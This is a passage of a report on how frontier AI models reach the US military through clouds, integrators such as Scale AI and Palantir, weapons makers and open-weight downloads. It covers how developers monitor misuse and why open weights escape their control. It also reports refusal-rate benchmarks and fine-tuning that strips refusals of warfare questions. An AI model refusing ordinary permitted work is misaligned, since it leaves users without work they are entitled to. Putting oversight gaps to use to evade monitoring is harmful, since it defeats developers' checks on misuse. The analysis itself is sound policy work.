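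Claude was the first frontier model from outside Amazon on Bedrock in both classified clouds. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* announced the Top Secret service in early 2025. At launch, the service offered only Claude and an Amazon model that helps software search documents by meaning. AWS planned to add ready-made tools for building agents and for connecting models to an agency's documents later. Customers who wanted such tools at launch had to build them or buy them from an integrator.

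Bedrock became available in AWS's Secret cloud on November 22, 2025, with Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 and two Amazon models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025). By then, Claude had been available at the Secret level for a year through Palantir, which used SageMaker instead of Bedrock.

The table compares when each service gained approval or launched at each level.

| Level | OpenAI's models on Azure | Claude on Bedrock | OpenAI's models on Bedrock |
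|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive unclassified (IL4 and IL5) | September 2024 | May 2025 | June 2026 |
| Secret (IL6) | February 2025 | November 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Top Secret | January 2025 | Early 2025 | Unconfirmed |

Amazon now offers OpenAI's models to government customers, at least for unclassified work. AWS made GPT-5.4 available in GovCloud on June 3 (AWS, 2026). Approval for IL4 and IL5 followed on June 25, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The March deal also covered classified work, but these launches were all in GovCloud, and it is unclear whether the models run in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds.

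The three weeks between those two dates show that a model can be in a government region without being available for defense work. Approval on Bedrock applies to specific models. In May 2025, it covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and two versions of Llama 3, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025). A Pentagon office that wants a newer model has to check whether that model is also approved.

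GovCloud now offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and NVIDIA, along with Amazon's own. AWS promotes this range as protection against depending on one developer, and says an agency can keep working if one model becomes unavailable. The models share an API, so a customer can switch between them without buying from a new supplier. As with Palantir's software, the customer still has to retest its workflows.

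Buying through Amazon is also convenient for agencies that are already customers, because they can add a frontier model to their cloud account much as they would add storage. The Decoder's *OpenAI models now available on Amazon Web Services* reports that OpenAI's models cost the same there as directly from OpenAI, and that spending on them counts toward existing AWS contracts.

### Terms and monitoring on Bedrock

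Anthropic has a more direct legal relationship with Bedrock customers than OpenAI has with Azure customers. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names Anthropic as the seller of Claude. Customers agree to Anthropic's commercial terms, which include its usage policy, and AWS treats the first use of a model as acceptance. An agency that wants its lawyers to read the terms first has to block access to the model until they finish.

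Under these terms, Anthropic can ask a customer for information about how it uses Claude, and the customer must cooperate with reasonable requests. Anthropic can suspend access if it reasonably believes that the customer or its users are breaking the usage policy, and it can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. A negotiated government contract may replace these standard terms, so they do not show what the Pentagon agreed to.

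Anthropic would have trouble using these rights because it cannot see customers' requests. AWS is better able to detect and act on misuse. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated systems may look for violations of AWS's terms and model developers' terms. AWS can ask customers to explain their use, and it can suspend those who break the rules or do not reply. Enforcement of Anthropic's usage policy therefore depends partly on AWS's willingness to investigate its own customers.

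Which requests AWS stores depends on the model. For OpenAI's closed models, Bedrock's general rules let AWS store requests for up to 30 days if a safety classifier has flagged them, so that automated systems can check them for abuse. AWS stores all requests to Claude Fable 5, while older Claude models do not require any storage.

Customers can set Amazon Bedrock to store nothing, but Bedrock then blocks requests to any model that requires storage. AWS, together with the model's developer, decides case by case whether to exempt an account from the storage requirement. Developers cannot read the results of monitoring, but they can require the cloud provider to watch for misuse, and they help decide which customers are exempt.

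AWS promises that in GovCloud, no operator, including AWS and the model developers, can access requests, answers or weights while a model is running. But Bedrock's general rules make an exception for abuse detection. Storing requests for later checks would not break the promise, as long as nobody can look into the running model. For the Top Secret cloud, AWS said at launch that Bedrock would not keep requests or share them with developers. This protects classified data, but it would also leave no stored requests on Bedrock from which anyone could later detect misuse.

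### Google and Oracle

Google develops Gemini and runs its own cloud, so it can offer the model to agencies directly, as it does at IL4 and IL5. It also sells an air-gapped version of its cloud that can run on a customer's premises. Google owns both the model and the cloud software in that version, but it may see little of how the customer uses them.

Oracle also joined the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements. It does not train a leading frontier model, so its main role is to host other companies' models.

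### How GenAI.mil compares

The clouds described so far mostly serve people who build software. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own platform for unclassified work, lets staff chat with frontier models without building an application or choosing a cloud. In late August 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to the platform.

Two officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, had different experiences with the tool. One used it for everything possible and refused to look at staff members' work that hadn't been run through AI at least once. The official admitted the tool was imperfect and said the rule was partly meant to make people learn a new skill.

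The other official found GenAI.mil far less useful than commercial AI. It had no API, the official said, and could not work inside an email inbox or be used to build agents. The official estimated that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home. This is only one person's estimate, and it compares different tools and computer systems as well as different models. But the missing features matter because they let a model find information and complete tasks without someone copying text back and forth.

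The complaint about agents may not apply to everyone. In July 2026, members of the GenAI.mil task force taught sailors in Hawaii how to build AI agents. Perhaps some users did not have the feature yet, or the official wanted agents that could work across email and other government software.

Azure Government and GovCloud already offer API access, and Microsoft's agent service became available the same week the officials spoke. An office that needs more than GenAI.mil provides can use one of these clouds, but it has to pay for the service, obtain an authority to operate and find people to build the application. Many offices lack those people, which is one reason they buy finished systems from integrators.

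## What does Scale AI do between developers and the military?

Scale AI is an integrator like Palantir, but it also prepares training data for AI systems and writes tests that the Pentagon can use to compare models. Scale can therefore influence which models the military buys and how they behave once installed.

### Labeling military data

Scale first became known for labeling data for AI developers, and the military buys the same service. An annotator might outline each ship in a radar image of a harbor and record its type. Engineers train a computer-vision model on many such examples, then check its accuracy on labeled images kept out of training. In 2024, Scale's center in St. Louis produced millions of labels for geographic data, according to Scale AI's *Scale Public Sector* (2025). Scale also helped the Air Force and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial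 technology, develop models that detect vessels at sea.

Data work was the first project under Scale's main Pentagon agreement. In September 2025, the Chief Digital and AI Office signed a five-year agreement with a ceiling of $100 million and committed $40.7 million to "AI-ready data", according to Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025). The office raised the ceiling to $500 million in May 2026. Dan Tadross, who leads Scale's public sector business, said the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the original agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026).

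Any part of the Pentagon can order any Scale product under this agreement without holding a new competition, and the AI office pays some of the cost. Scale's head of defense, Harris (2026), wrote in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* that Army, Navy and Marine Corps offices have already used the agreement. An office that buys labeled images from Scale can therefore add Scale's language-model products fairly easily, so it has less reason to compare them with a rival's.

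### Donovan

Donovan, Scale's application for analysts and planners, does some of the same work as Palantir's AIP. Scale introduced it in May 2023 with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and described it as the first language model on a classified network, according to Intelligence Community News' *Scale AI deploying first LLM on a government classified network*. That was 18 months before Claude became available through Palantir, but the models in Donovan then were much weaker. An early list from Scale included OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Cohere's Command and Meta's Llama 2.

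Donovan answers questions using the customer's own documents, with citations, and lets customers build agents without writing code. Scale AI's current product page, *Donovan*, shows an example agent set up through its system prompt to act as a military intelligence analyst and cite its sources. The agent draws on Defense Department policy documents and GDELT, a public database of world events, and uses Llama 3.3 to write the answer.

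The Defense Logistics Agency, which manages the military's supply chain, signed a research contract to use Donovan for routine tasks and data analysis. As of 2026, military offices can order Donovan for unclassified, Secret and Top Secret networks through the AI office's agreement. Like AIP, Donovan works with models from several developers or with the customer's own. The examples on its product page show only Llama and Google's Gemma models from 2024, though customers may well have newer ones.

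### Defense Llama

Scale developed Defense Llama partly because, in its tests with combatant commands and a Marine Corps school, commercial models often refused to answer officers' questions about warfare. Tadross said that an officer who is told to "seek a diplomatic solution" during an exercise will "slam the laptop closed", according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024).

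Scale dealt with this by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3, which means training it further on examples of the answers Scale wanted. The training material included military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policies. Scale's staff also gave the model examples of preferred responses that followed the intelligence agencies' style guides. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) gives the example of a planner asking the model how an enemy might attack a US base and how to counter the attack.

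Anthropic itself made Claude Gov less restrictive, but Scale AI could do this work on Llama because it had the weights. Meta still collaborated on the project, and announced on the day of the launch that it was allowing military use of its models.

Scale offers Defense Llama only inside Donovan and has not announced a separate military contract for it. In 2024, Tadross said users at combatant commands already had access, but would not name the units or networks. Scale was still advertising the model in autumn 2026.

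For most government work, Scale now recommends building instructions, tools and tests around a strong existing model without retraining it. Mohamed gave this advice in *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*, a November 2026 post on Scale's website. He considered fine-tuning worthwhile when sensitive work has to run on a smaller model on the agency's premises, or when no frontier model can do the task. Defense Llama may still suit isolated networks, but a frontier model with fewer refusals would remove much of the original reason for it.

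### Thunderforge

In March 2025, the DIU chose Scale as the prime contractor for Thunderforge, a prototype for planning military campaigns. The first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025) reported that the contract's value was undisclosed.

Planners have to read large amounts of information, compare courses of action and write detailed orders, often in a hurry. The DIU wanted software that could summarize the information, draft plans and orders, and run automated wargames to compare each option's advantages and risks, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025).

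Scale supplied the agents for Thunderforge, Microsoft supplied language models, and the weapons maker Anduril connected Scale's technology to the modeling and simulation tools in its Lattice software, according to Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025). An agent could, for example, ask a model for three draft plans, have Lattice simulate them and ask the model to explain the results. Scale did not name Microsoft's models. If they came from OpenAI, OpenAI supplied Microsoft, which supplied Scale, and only Scale was responsible to the DIU for the finished system.

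The DIU planned to extend Thunderforge to other combatant commands if the prototype worked well. It is unclear whether that has happened. Harris's May 2026 list of what the Pentagon can order from Scale includes Donovan but not Thunderforge, which had its own contract.

### What a military evaluation measures

In February 2024, the Pentagon's AI office gave Scale a one-year contract to develop a framework for testing language models. This kind of testing helps the Pentagon choose a model, unlike the checks done before a new version of Claude enters use.

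Language models are harder to test than image models because several differently worded answers may all be correct. Scale therefore planned to have Pentagon personnel help write pairs of questions and good answers, with several layers of review, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing and evaluating* (2024). Testers keep these questions out of a model's training data so that it cannot repeat memorized answers. They can then record the results on a model card, a short document about the uses that suit a model.

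In Scale's 2024 demonstration of Defense Llama, a military planner asked which munition would destroy a hardened structure while limiting damage to a nearby civilian building. Defense Llama answered at length, discussing the target's hardness, the distance to the civilian building and the time available. Another commercial model apologized and declined. The question works well as a test item, and on a test of refusals Defense Llama passes while the other model fails.

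A test of accuracy could give a different result. Scale's website advertised Defense Llama with a similar question about bombs for an F-35B and an answer recommending three weapons of 500 to 2,000 pounds. Munitions experts told The Intercept (2024) that the answer was useless. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb disposal technician, said it misidentified warheads and that the United States has no 500-pound bomb of the type described. He also said nobody could give sensible advice without knowing more about the building. An evaluator who prioritized accuracy might score a model highest for asking for those details. Scale replied that the example was hypothetical and did not represent its deployed model's output.

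Some evaluations measure a model's tendencies instead of its knowledge. Researchers from CSIS and Scale wrote 400 foreign-policy scenarios, including disputes in which a model had to recommend how a country should respond (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*). Some disputes offered a peaceful option, a threat or show of force, and an attack. The researchers rated an attack as the most escalatory choice and a cyber operation as a middle one. They varied the countries in the scenarios to produce more than 66,000 questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, was significantly more escalatory than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The researchers said that these questions have no objectively correct answers, so the buyer has to decide how much escalation is acceptable.

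### How a test can influence purchases

The Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", according to contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit (Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). A supplier that scores badly on a refusal test could therefore lose business, even if it would have scored much better on different questions.

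EdgeRunner AI, a company that develops its own military models, tested 31 public models on questions likely to trigger refusals. US Army veterans wrote one set of 221 questions, and an AI model generated another set of 1,047. The test software looked for phrases such as "I can't", then had another model judge whether the response was a refusal. The table shows the share of questions that five of the models answered, as reported in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026).

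| Model | Veterans' questions | AI-generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 11.7% |
| Cohere Command R+ | 17.5% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 2.1% |

A buyer would strongly prefer Grok to Command R+ based on the veterans' questions, but would prefer Command R+ based on the AI-generated ones. The veterans' set is more trustworthy because the AI-generated set includes unrealistic and unanswerable questions, but neither measures whether the answers are correct. The scores also come from public versions of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned a blank response to 12.8 percent of the veterans' questions, probably because of a filter outside the model that a military supplier could remove.

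A model's score also depends on how much preparation it gets. Mohamed estimates that revising the instructions for a task typically raises a model's score from about 70 percent to the high 80s or low 90s. An integrator that spent weeks writing instructions for one model and an afternoon writing them for another could make the first look far better, even if the two were equally capable.

The test can also give its writer influence over which models agencies choose after the first purchase. Mohamed expects agencies to replace models every few months and recommends scoring every change on the same set of questions.

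### Meta's stake and Scale's conflict of interest

Scale has a commercial interest in the results of its own tests. Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense* reports that the company tests its adapted Llama models on Defense Department benchmarks that it created itself. A model might do well because it is good at military work, or because its trainers and the test's writers had the same idea of a good answer. Donovan's product page also has a sample comparison in which a Llama model with 70 billion weights beats a Gemma model with 7 billion. The comparison is only an illustration, but one would expect the larger model to win.

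Meta's investment created a second conflict. In June 2025, Meta bought 49 percent of Scale in a deal that valued the company at more than $29 billion (Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025)). The shares have no voting rights. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work but stayed on Scale's board. Scale could now be comparing its largest investor's models with those of competitors.

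Scale said that it remained independent and would not give Meta access to its internal systems or customers' confidential information. According to *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025), Scale's conflict-of-interest rules include recusal, and Wang has no part in daily operations. Jason Droege, then interim chief executive, said that Meta had no "preferential access" (Bloomberg, *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025).

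These answers mainly address the fear that Meta would learn its competitors' secrets. Verdict reported that Microsoft and xAI were considering leaving Scale after the deal. Scale did not explain how it would keep its tests fair to other developers' models. The Pentagon does not appear to have addressed the issue publicly either, but its AI office quintupled the ceiling of Scale's agreement less than a year after Meta invested.

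There is no public evidence that Scale has skewed a military test in Meta's favor. Its staff helped publish the unflattering result about Llama 3.1 8B in March 2025, when Meta already held a smaller stake in the company. Scale's own sales may also be a stronger incentive for bias than Meta's investment. Scale was testing models and selling Defense Llama before the deal, and it would have a reason to favor products it had adapted no matter who owned its shares.

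That reason is becoming stronger as Scale's business changes. In July 2026, Scale chose Francis deSouza, formerly of Google Cloud, as its chief executive. Its applications business was on track to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026). As more of Scale's income comes from applications rather than developers, it has less to lose by disappointing a developer and more to gain when its own products score well.

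Mohamed advises agencies to agree on the scoring criteria before anyone adjusts the system, and to make sure an outside regulator can rerun the test. The Pentagon could similarly have a company with no model to sell rerun Scale's military tests, using criteria agreed in advance. This would only partly solve the problem, because developers would still have trouble challenging a bad score if the Pentagon kept the questions secret, as it would have to so that models aren't trained on them.

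## How do weapons makers build frontier models into their systems?

Anduril, Lockheed Martin and other weapons makers have announced partnerships with OpenAI, Meta and Google since late 2024. In the publicly known designs, a frontier model interprets information or turns a person's words into instructions for other software, while specialized programs still track targets and aim weapons. Most of these projects are announcements, prototypes or contest entries, and few are known to be in service. Contractors can also build products on open-weight models without telling the developer.

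### What language models add to older software

A mission system is the software that crews and commanders use to run an operation. It collects sensor data, displays the situation and passes on orders. In such a system, a language model can summarize long series of sensor reports, propose plans, fill in commands for other programs or translate spoken orders. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can also answer questions about what a camera shows.

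Older software does the work that depends on fast, exact calculation. Tracking software combines repeated radar or camera readings to estimate where an object is and how fast it is moving. Fire control software calculates where to aim and when to shoot, and guidance software steers a missile after launch. These programs repeat their calculations many times a second, and engineers can measure their errors in advance. A large language model is slower and may give different answers to the same question. It might need about two seconds for a short answer, and a drone flying at 150 kilometers an hour covers more than 80 meters in that time.

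The Pentagon often buys this specialized software separately. In October 2025, the Army and the Defense Innovation Unit chose Anduril in a competition for counter-drone fire control (Ames (2025), in *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*). The Air Force also splits the work on its "drone wingmen", uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside piloted fighters. Anduril and General Atomics won contracts to build the aircraft in June 2026, while six other companies compete to develop the autonomy software (Novelly (2026), in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). The company that builds an aircraft may therefore not be the one that decides whether its software includes a frontier model.

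### Deciding whether to shoot down a drone

Anduril and OpenAI announced a drone defense partnership in December 2024. They wanted to improve the military's ability to "detect, assess and respond to" aerial threats in real time, according to ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024). OpenAI's models would work with Lattice, Anduril's software for connecting sensors, vehicles and weapons. Anduril said the models would learn from Anduril's library of data on drone threats and operations, Military Times (2024) reported.

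Suppose a radar at a military base picks up a small object. Tracking software follows it, and a computer-vision model labels it a four-rotor drone. A language model could then compare the track with recent incident reports and the schedule of friendly flights. Its summary for the operator might be that the object resembles the drones in last week's attack and that no friendly aircraft should be in the area. The operator decides whether to shoot, and if so, fire-control software aims the weapon.

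In this example, the language model is used just before the decision to fire and plays no part in aiming. An Anduril spokesperson described a similar role for OpenAI's models, telling Defense One (2024) that they would help assess threats and give operators the information to make better decisions.

A model that only gives advice can still affect who gets shot at. An operator with 20 seconds to decide cannot reread the incident reports, so a mistaken summary could determine their decision. The word "respond" in the announcement is also broad enough to cover recommending a weapon. A developer that wants to keep its model from influencing the decision would need to know what the operator sees, how long they have to decide and whether the screen shows the underlying evidence. Anduril controls most of that through its design of Lattice.

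The partnership was at an early stage when the companies announced it. Anduril said they would "explore" how to use the models, and neither company disclosed whether the partnership involved funding. But the Pentagon was already experimenting with Lattice in the Pacific and the Middle East.

In October 2026, Anduril won an Army contract worth up to $1.8 billion to continue expanding the service's new battlefield command system (Ceder, 2026, *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system*). A frontier model inside that system could reach many soldiers. But neither this contract nor the earlier fire-control award is evidence that OpenAI's models are in the products the Army is buying.

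### Giving spoken orders to drone swarms

By February 2026, OpenAI had partnered with two companies that the Pentagon had chosen for a contest to develop voice-controlled software for drone swarms. One of the bids came from a team led by Applied Intuition, which makes software for autonomous vehicles. OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, according to people familiar with the plans cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). They said it would not operate the swarm, connect weapons or have authority over targets.

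A commander might say, "Search the east bank and report any vehicles." The model would turn this sentence into a command in a fixed format that specifies the area, the task and perhaps the number of drones. Other software would divide the area among the drones and fly them. Each drone needs considerable onboard computing power because jamming can cut its communications (DroneDJ, 2026). A drone that loses contact may have to continue with the last order it received, even if the model misinterpreted the commander's instruction.

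Several defense officials were worried about putting generative AI into weapons and wanted to restrict it to translating commands, according to The Decoder. If the model only translates commands into a fixed format, ordinary software can check each command against a list of permitted areas and actions, and show it to the commander for approval before any drone moves.

But translating an order sometimes requires interpreting it. "Keep them away from the bridge" could mean blocking enemy vehicles or holding back the commander's own drones. The model has to choose a meaning or ask, and the wrong choice could send armed drones to the wrong place. The restriction therefore works best when a person confirms the translated command. The company building the swarm software, not OpenAI, is responsible for that step.

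An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would ensure that its tools were used in line with its policies. Other competitors may accept fewer limits. SpaceX and xAI also entered the contest, with a broader role than OpenAI's, according to The Decoder. The Pentagon's plans go further than the officials advised. Its January 2026 AI strategy calls for using AI agents widely on the battlefield.

### Headsets that display information and control drones

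In May 2025, Anduril and Meta announced that they would develop headsets and other wearable equipment for the US military, including a helmet with virtual and augmented reality. The products should improve soldiers' perception and let them control autonomous vehicles easily, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Teams Up With Anduril to Make AI-Powered Military Products* (2025). The work was part of a headset contract that Anduril had taken over from Microsoft, according to *Meta and Anduril work on mixed reality devices for the US military* (Bort, 2025).

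Anduril later introduced EagleEye, a family of helmet-based products that combine mission planning, perception and control of uncrewed vehicles (Frag Out! Magazine, *Anduril’s EagleEye Puts Mission Command and AI Directly into the Warfighter’s Helmet*). The head of Anduril's Australian business said in November 2025 that the US Army would test EagleEye in 2026 (Majumdar, *Anduril promotes new AI-based combat helmet for Australia*). Anduril also planned to have a different prototype, which combined Lattice with night-vision goggles from the military electronics maker L3Harris, ready for an Army exercise in summer 2026 (Munoz, *Special Report*). These plans are for testing, and ordinary infantry units may not receive any of the equipment for some time.

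A helmet can use AI without containing a frontier model. Computer vision can outline a person in a night-vision image, and ordinary mapping software can show where other soldiers are. A language model becomes useful when a soldier wants to ask a question aloud or give an order to several machines at once. Meta can contribute to a headset without supplying a language model, because it has made consumer headsets since it bought Oculus VR in 2014. Palmer Luckey, who co-founded Oculus, also co-founded Anduril.

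The chief executive of Rivet, a startup developing smart glasses for soldiers, wants a soldier to command an AI agent that in turn commands robots and drones (Terrill, 2026, *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*). Besides translating the soldier's orders, such an agent would decide how to carry them out. If told to find a safe route across a valley, it might choose how many drones to send, where to send them and when to call them back. The soldier would approve the goal but might never see the individual commands to the drones.

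### Gemini at Lockheed Martin

Lockheed Martin's agreement with Google is mainly meant to help Lockheed's own employees. Lockheed Martin (2025) announced in March that it intended to add Google's generative AI to its AI Factory, the company's internal system for training and running models. The AI Factory also uses open-source technology and models from other suppliers.

In October, the companies announced a more specific plan to run Google's Gemini models on Lockheed's premises, including on air-gapped systems, and make them available to staff across the company, according to Lockheed Martin (2025). The companies planned to start with unclassified systems and add classified ones later (Google Cloud's *Lockheed Martin and Google Public Sector to Bring Generative AI* (2025)). The intended uses included aerospace, space exploration and cybersecurity.

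An engineer could ask Gemini to compare two design documents or find an error in test software. Gemini could influence a weapon's design without being part of the finished weapon, and an uncaught mistake could remain in the product. Google would struggle to find out which weapons its model had helped design, because the work would happen on Lockheed's own systems.

### Hosted and open-weight models

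A contractor's choice of model also determines how much it depends on the developer. A hosted model runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers, while a contractor can run an open-weight model on its own machines. Gemini at Lockheed falls between the two because it runs on Lockheed's premises, but Google has not published its weights.

| | Hosted model | Closed model on the contractor's premises | Open-weight model |
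|---|---|---|---|
| How the contractor gets it | Through an account with the developer or a cloud provider | Through an agreement with the developer or its reseller | By downloading the weights |
| Who can record requests | The company running the model | The contractor | Whoever runs the copy |
| How a new version arrives | The host adds it | The contractor installs what the developer supplies | The user decides whether to download it |
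| How the developer can end use | By withdrawing access | By ending the agreement and relying on the contractor to comply | No practical way once someone has a copy |

Weapons makers have a strong practical reason to want models that run locally, because an enemy can jam a radio link or destroy a data center. Dan Tadross of Scale AI said in Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025) that in a war with such an enemy, "I'm not going to be able to radio back to mainland". The military is looking for ways around this. *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* (Tucker, 2026) describes a pilot program in the Pacific that brings advanced tools to front-line units.

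Llama, which Meta opened to US defense agencies and contractors in November 2024, was an early choice for this kind of work. Contractors can now also choose OpenAI's open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 or NVIDIA's Nemotron models. OpenAI's models attracted significant interest from the US military and its contractors after their release in August 2025, partly because they can run offline and users can customize them (CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025)).

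### How EdgeRunner adapted OpenAI's model

EdgeRunner AI, the company that tested models' refusals of military questions, has published a detailed account of how it built a military product on an OpenAI model. EdgeRunner supplies software, not weapons, but a weapons maker could follow the same steps. The company started with gpt-oss-20b, which has about 20 billion weights and is small enough to run on a powerful laptop. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company retrained the model on 1.6 million questions and answers drawn from military documents and websites.

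Other language models prepared most of that material. One summarized each document, and another used the summary and a passage from the document to write question-and-answer pairs. A third checked each pair and accepted, corrected or rejected it. EdgeRunner then ran more than 40 rounds of training with different settings to learn how to add military knowledge without damaging the model's other abilities.

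The finished model runs entirely on the user's device. A soldier can select a document, ask a question about it and get an answer with links to the relevant passages. EdgeRunner's wider software also works on local servers, ordinary laptops and phones. It can record and export activity for the user's organization to review, and OpenAI does not need to receive any of those records.

EdgeRunner compared its model with GPT-5, which was OpenAI's leading hosted model at the time, on four sets of military questions. It tested both models on each set at three levels of reasoning, making 12 comparisons. EdgeRunner's model did significantly better in three and significantly worse in two, and the other seven showed no clear difference. The researchers concluded that a small, specialized model can match a leading cloud model on military tasks.

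The evidence for this is weaker than the totals suggest. EdgeRunner made three of the four test sets with a version of the process that had produced its training data. This could favor a model trained on similar questions, although EdgeRunner removed overlapping questions and had Army officers check the rest. A former Army cyber expert wrote the fourth set without AI. EdgeRunner's model made more errors than GPT-5 on that set at two of the three settings, but the set had only 142 questions, too few to show whether the differences were real.

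The most worrying result was that EdgeRunner's model made about 70 percent more errors than GPT-5 on questions for combat medics when both models used the most reasoning. The tests mostly measured knowledge of military publications, which is easier to put into a small model than the ability to plan an operation or use several tools. A contractor might reasonably accept a weaker model if the alternative is a cloud service that stops working under attack, but it would need to test the model on the exact job the model would do.

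### Why the developer cannot see or recall an open-weight model

OpenAI's part could end once EdgeRunner had downloaded the weights. The model works without contacting OpenAI, so OpenAI does not learn how many devices have a copy or what their users ask. If the model runs on an offline laptop, only the laptop's owner can have records of its use, and only if they chose to keep them.

OpenAI also cannot replace the copy with a safer version. If it found a dangerous flaw in gpt-oss-20b, it could publish a warning and a corrected model, but EdgeRunner and its customers would have to install the corrected model themselves. Users on an air-gapped network might not hear about the flaw quickly.

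Retraining can also reduce refusals, as Scale AI intended with Defense Llama. A developer may therefore publish a model that declines certain requests and not know that a military version answers them.

The license gives OpenAI little legal control either. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that allows anyone to modify and sell the model. The license does not prohibit military use, and OpenAI cannot revoke it from users who follow its terms.

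Meta kept more legal control over Llama by attaching its own license and usage policy. A large contractor would hesitate to break these terms openly, so Meta's earlier restrictions on military use probably kept some companies away. The change in November 2024 removed that obstacle. However, Meta could enforce its rules only if it learned of a violation, and it had no technical way to monitor for one. If Meta withdrew its permission now, contractors might stop using Llama for legal reasons, but their copies would still work.

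This independence appeals to the military. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals, combatant commanders and investors began calling small defense AI companies after the Pentagon removed Anthropic as a supplier. A company whose product uses an open-weight model can promise that no dispute with the developer will shut it down. But the company and its customer must then test the model, fix its faults and detect misuse themselves.

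## Who holds the contract, and whom do its terms bind?

A developer that releases a model's weights can restrict their use through a license but has few other means of control. The developer of a closed model can also set conditions by contract, but its contract is often with an intermediary, and a company can normally enforce a contract only against a party that agreed to it. The developer's ban then reaches a military user only if each company in the supply chain writes it into its agreement with the next, a practice called flow-down. Anthropic's partners accepted two bans on military uses of Claude. Since January 2026, the Pentagon's policy has been to keep such bans out of all its AI contracts.

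### Five kinds of agreement

In a prime contract, the government deals with the company that will deliver the finished product, as it does with Palantir for Maven. If that company needs someone else's model, it signs a subcontract to which the government is not a party. If the prime contractor then loses access to the model, it still has to deliver what it promised. Microsoft (2026) warned in its brief supporting Anthropic that a contractor with no workable substitute for Claude might need a waiver.

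A reseller sells the developer's product without building it into another product, usually under the developer's license. A cloud marketplace works similarly, but the legal seller varies. Customers accept Anthropic's terms when they use Claude on Amazon's Bedrock, but Microsoft's terms when they use OpenAI's models on Azure. In a direct prototype agreement, the developer and the Pentagon negotiate without an intermediary.

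| Agreement | Who signs it | Whom the developer's rules bind |
|---|---|---|
| Prime contract | The government and the main supplier | The government, if the contract includes the rules |
| Subcontract | The main supplier and the developer | The main supplier only |
| Reseller agreement | The developer and the reseller, who then sells to the government | The reseller, and the government if it accepts the developer's license |
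| Cloud marketplace terms | The customer and the cloud provider, sometimes with the developer as seller | The customer, if the terms include the developer's rules |
| Direct prototype agreement | The government and the developer | The government, as far as the two sides agree |

How far a seller's terms bind the government also depends on which purchasing rules apply, as the legal scholar Jessica Tillipman explained in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). For ordinary commercial software, the seller's standard terms, including its usage policy, are the starting point. The government can ask for broader rights, but the seller has to agree and may want more money. If an agency adds an AI feature to software it already licenses, the old license usually covers the feature too, because changing it would mean renegotiating the whole deal.

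A fully negotiated contract gives the government much more room to write its own terms. It also takes longer, so agencies often avoid it when they buy AI. Prototype agreements are quicker because most are "other transactions", a legal form outside the government's main purchasing rulebook. Other transactions have few default terms, so the government can use them to secure broad rights, and a developer can use them to secure limits.

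### Following one ban through the chain

Anthropic's public usage policy forbids customers from surveilling people without their consent. Intelligence agencies could hardly work under that rule, so Anthropic wrote a government addendum that allows the analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). By January 2026, the version for Pentagon work also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon through their platforms had agreed to this version.

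The ban had therefore reached the integrators. The following account of the next two steps is hypothetical, because neither the integrators' agreements with Anthropic nor the relevant prime contracts are public.

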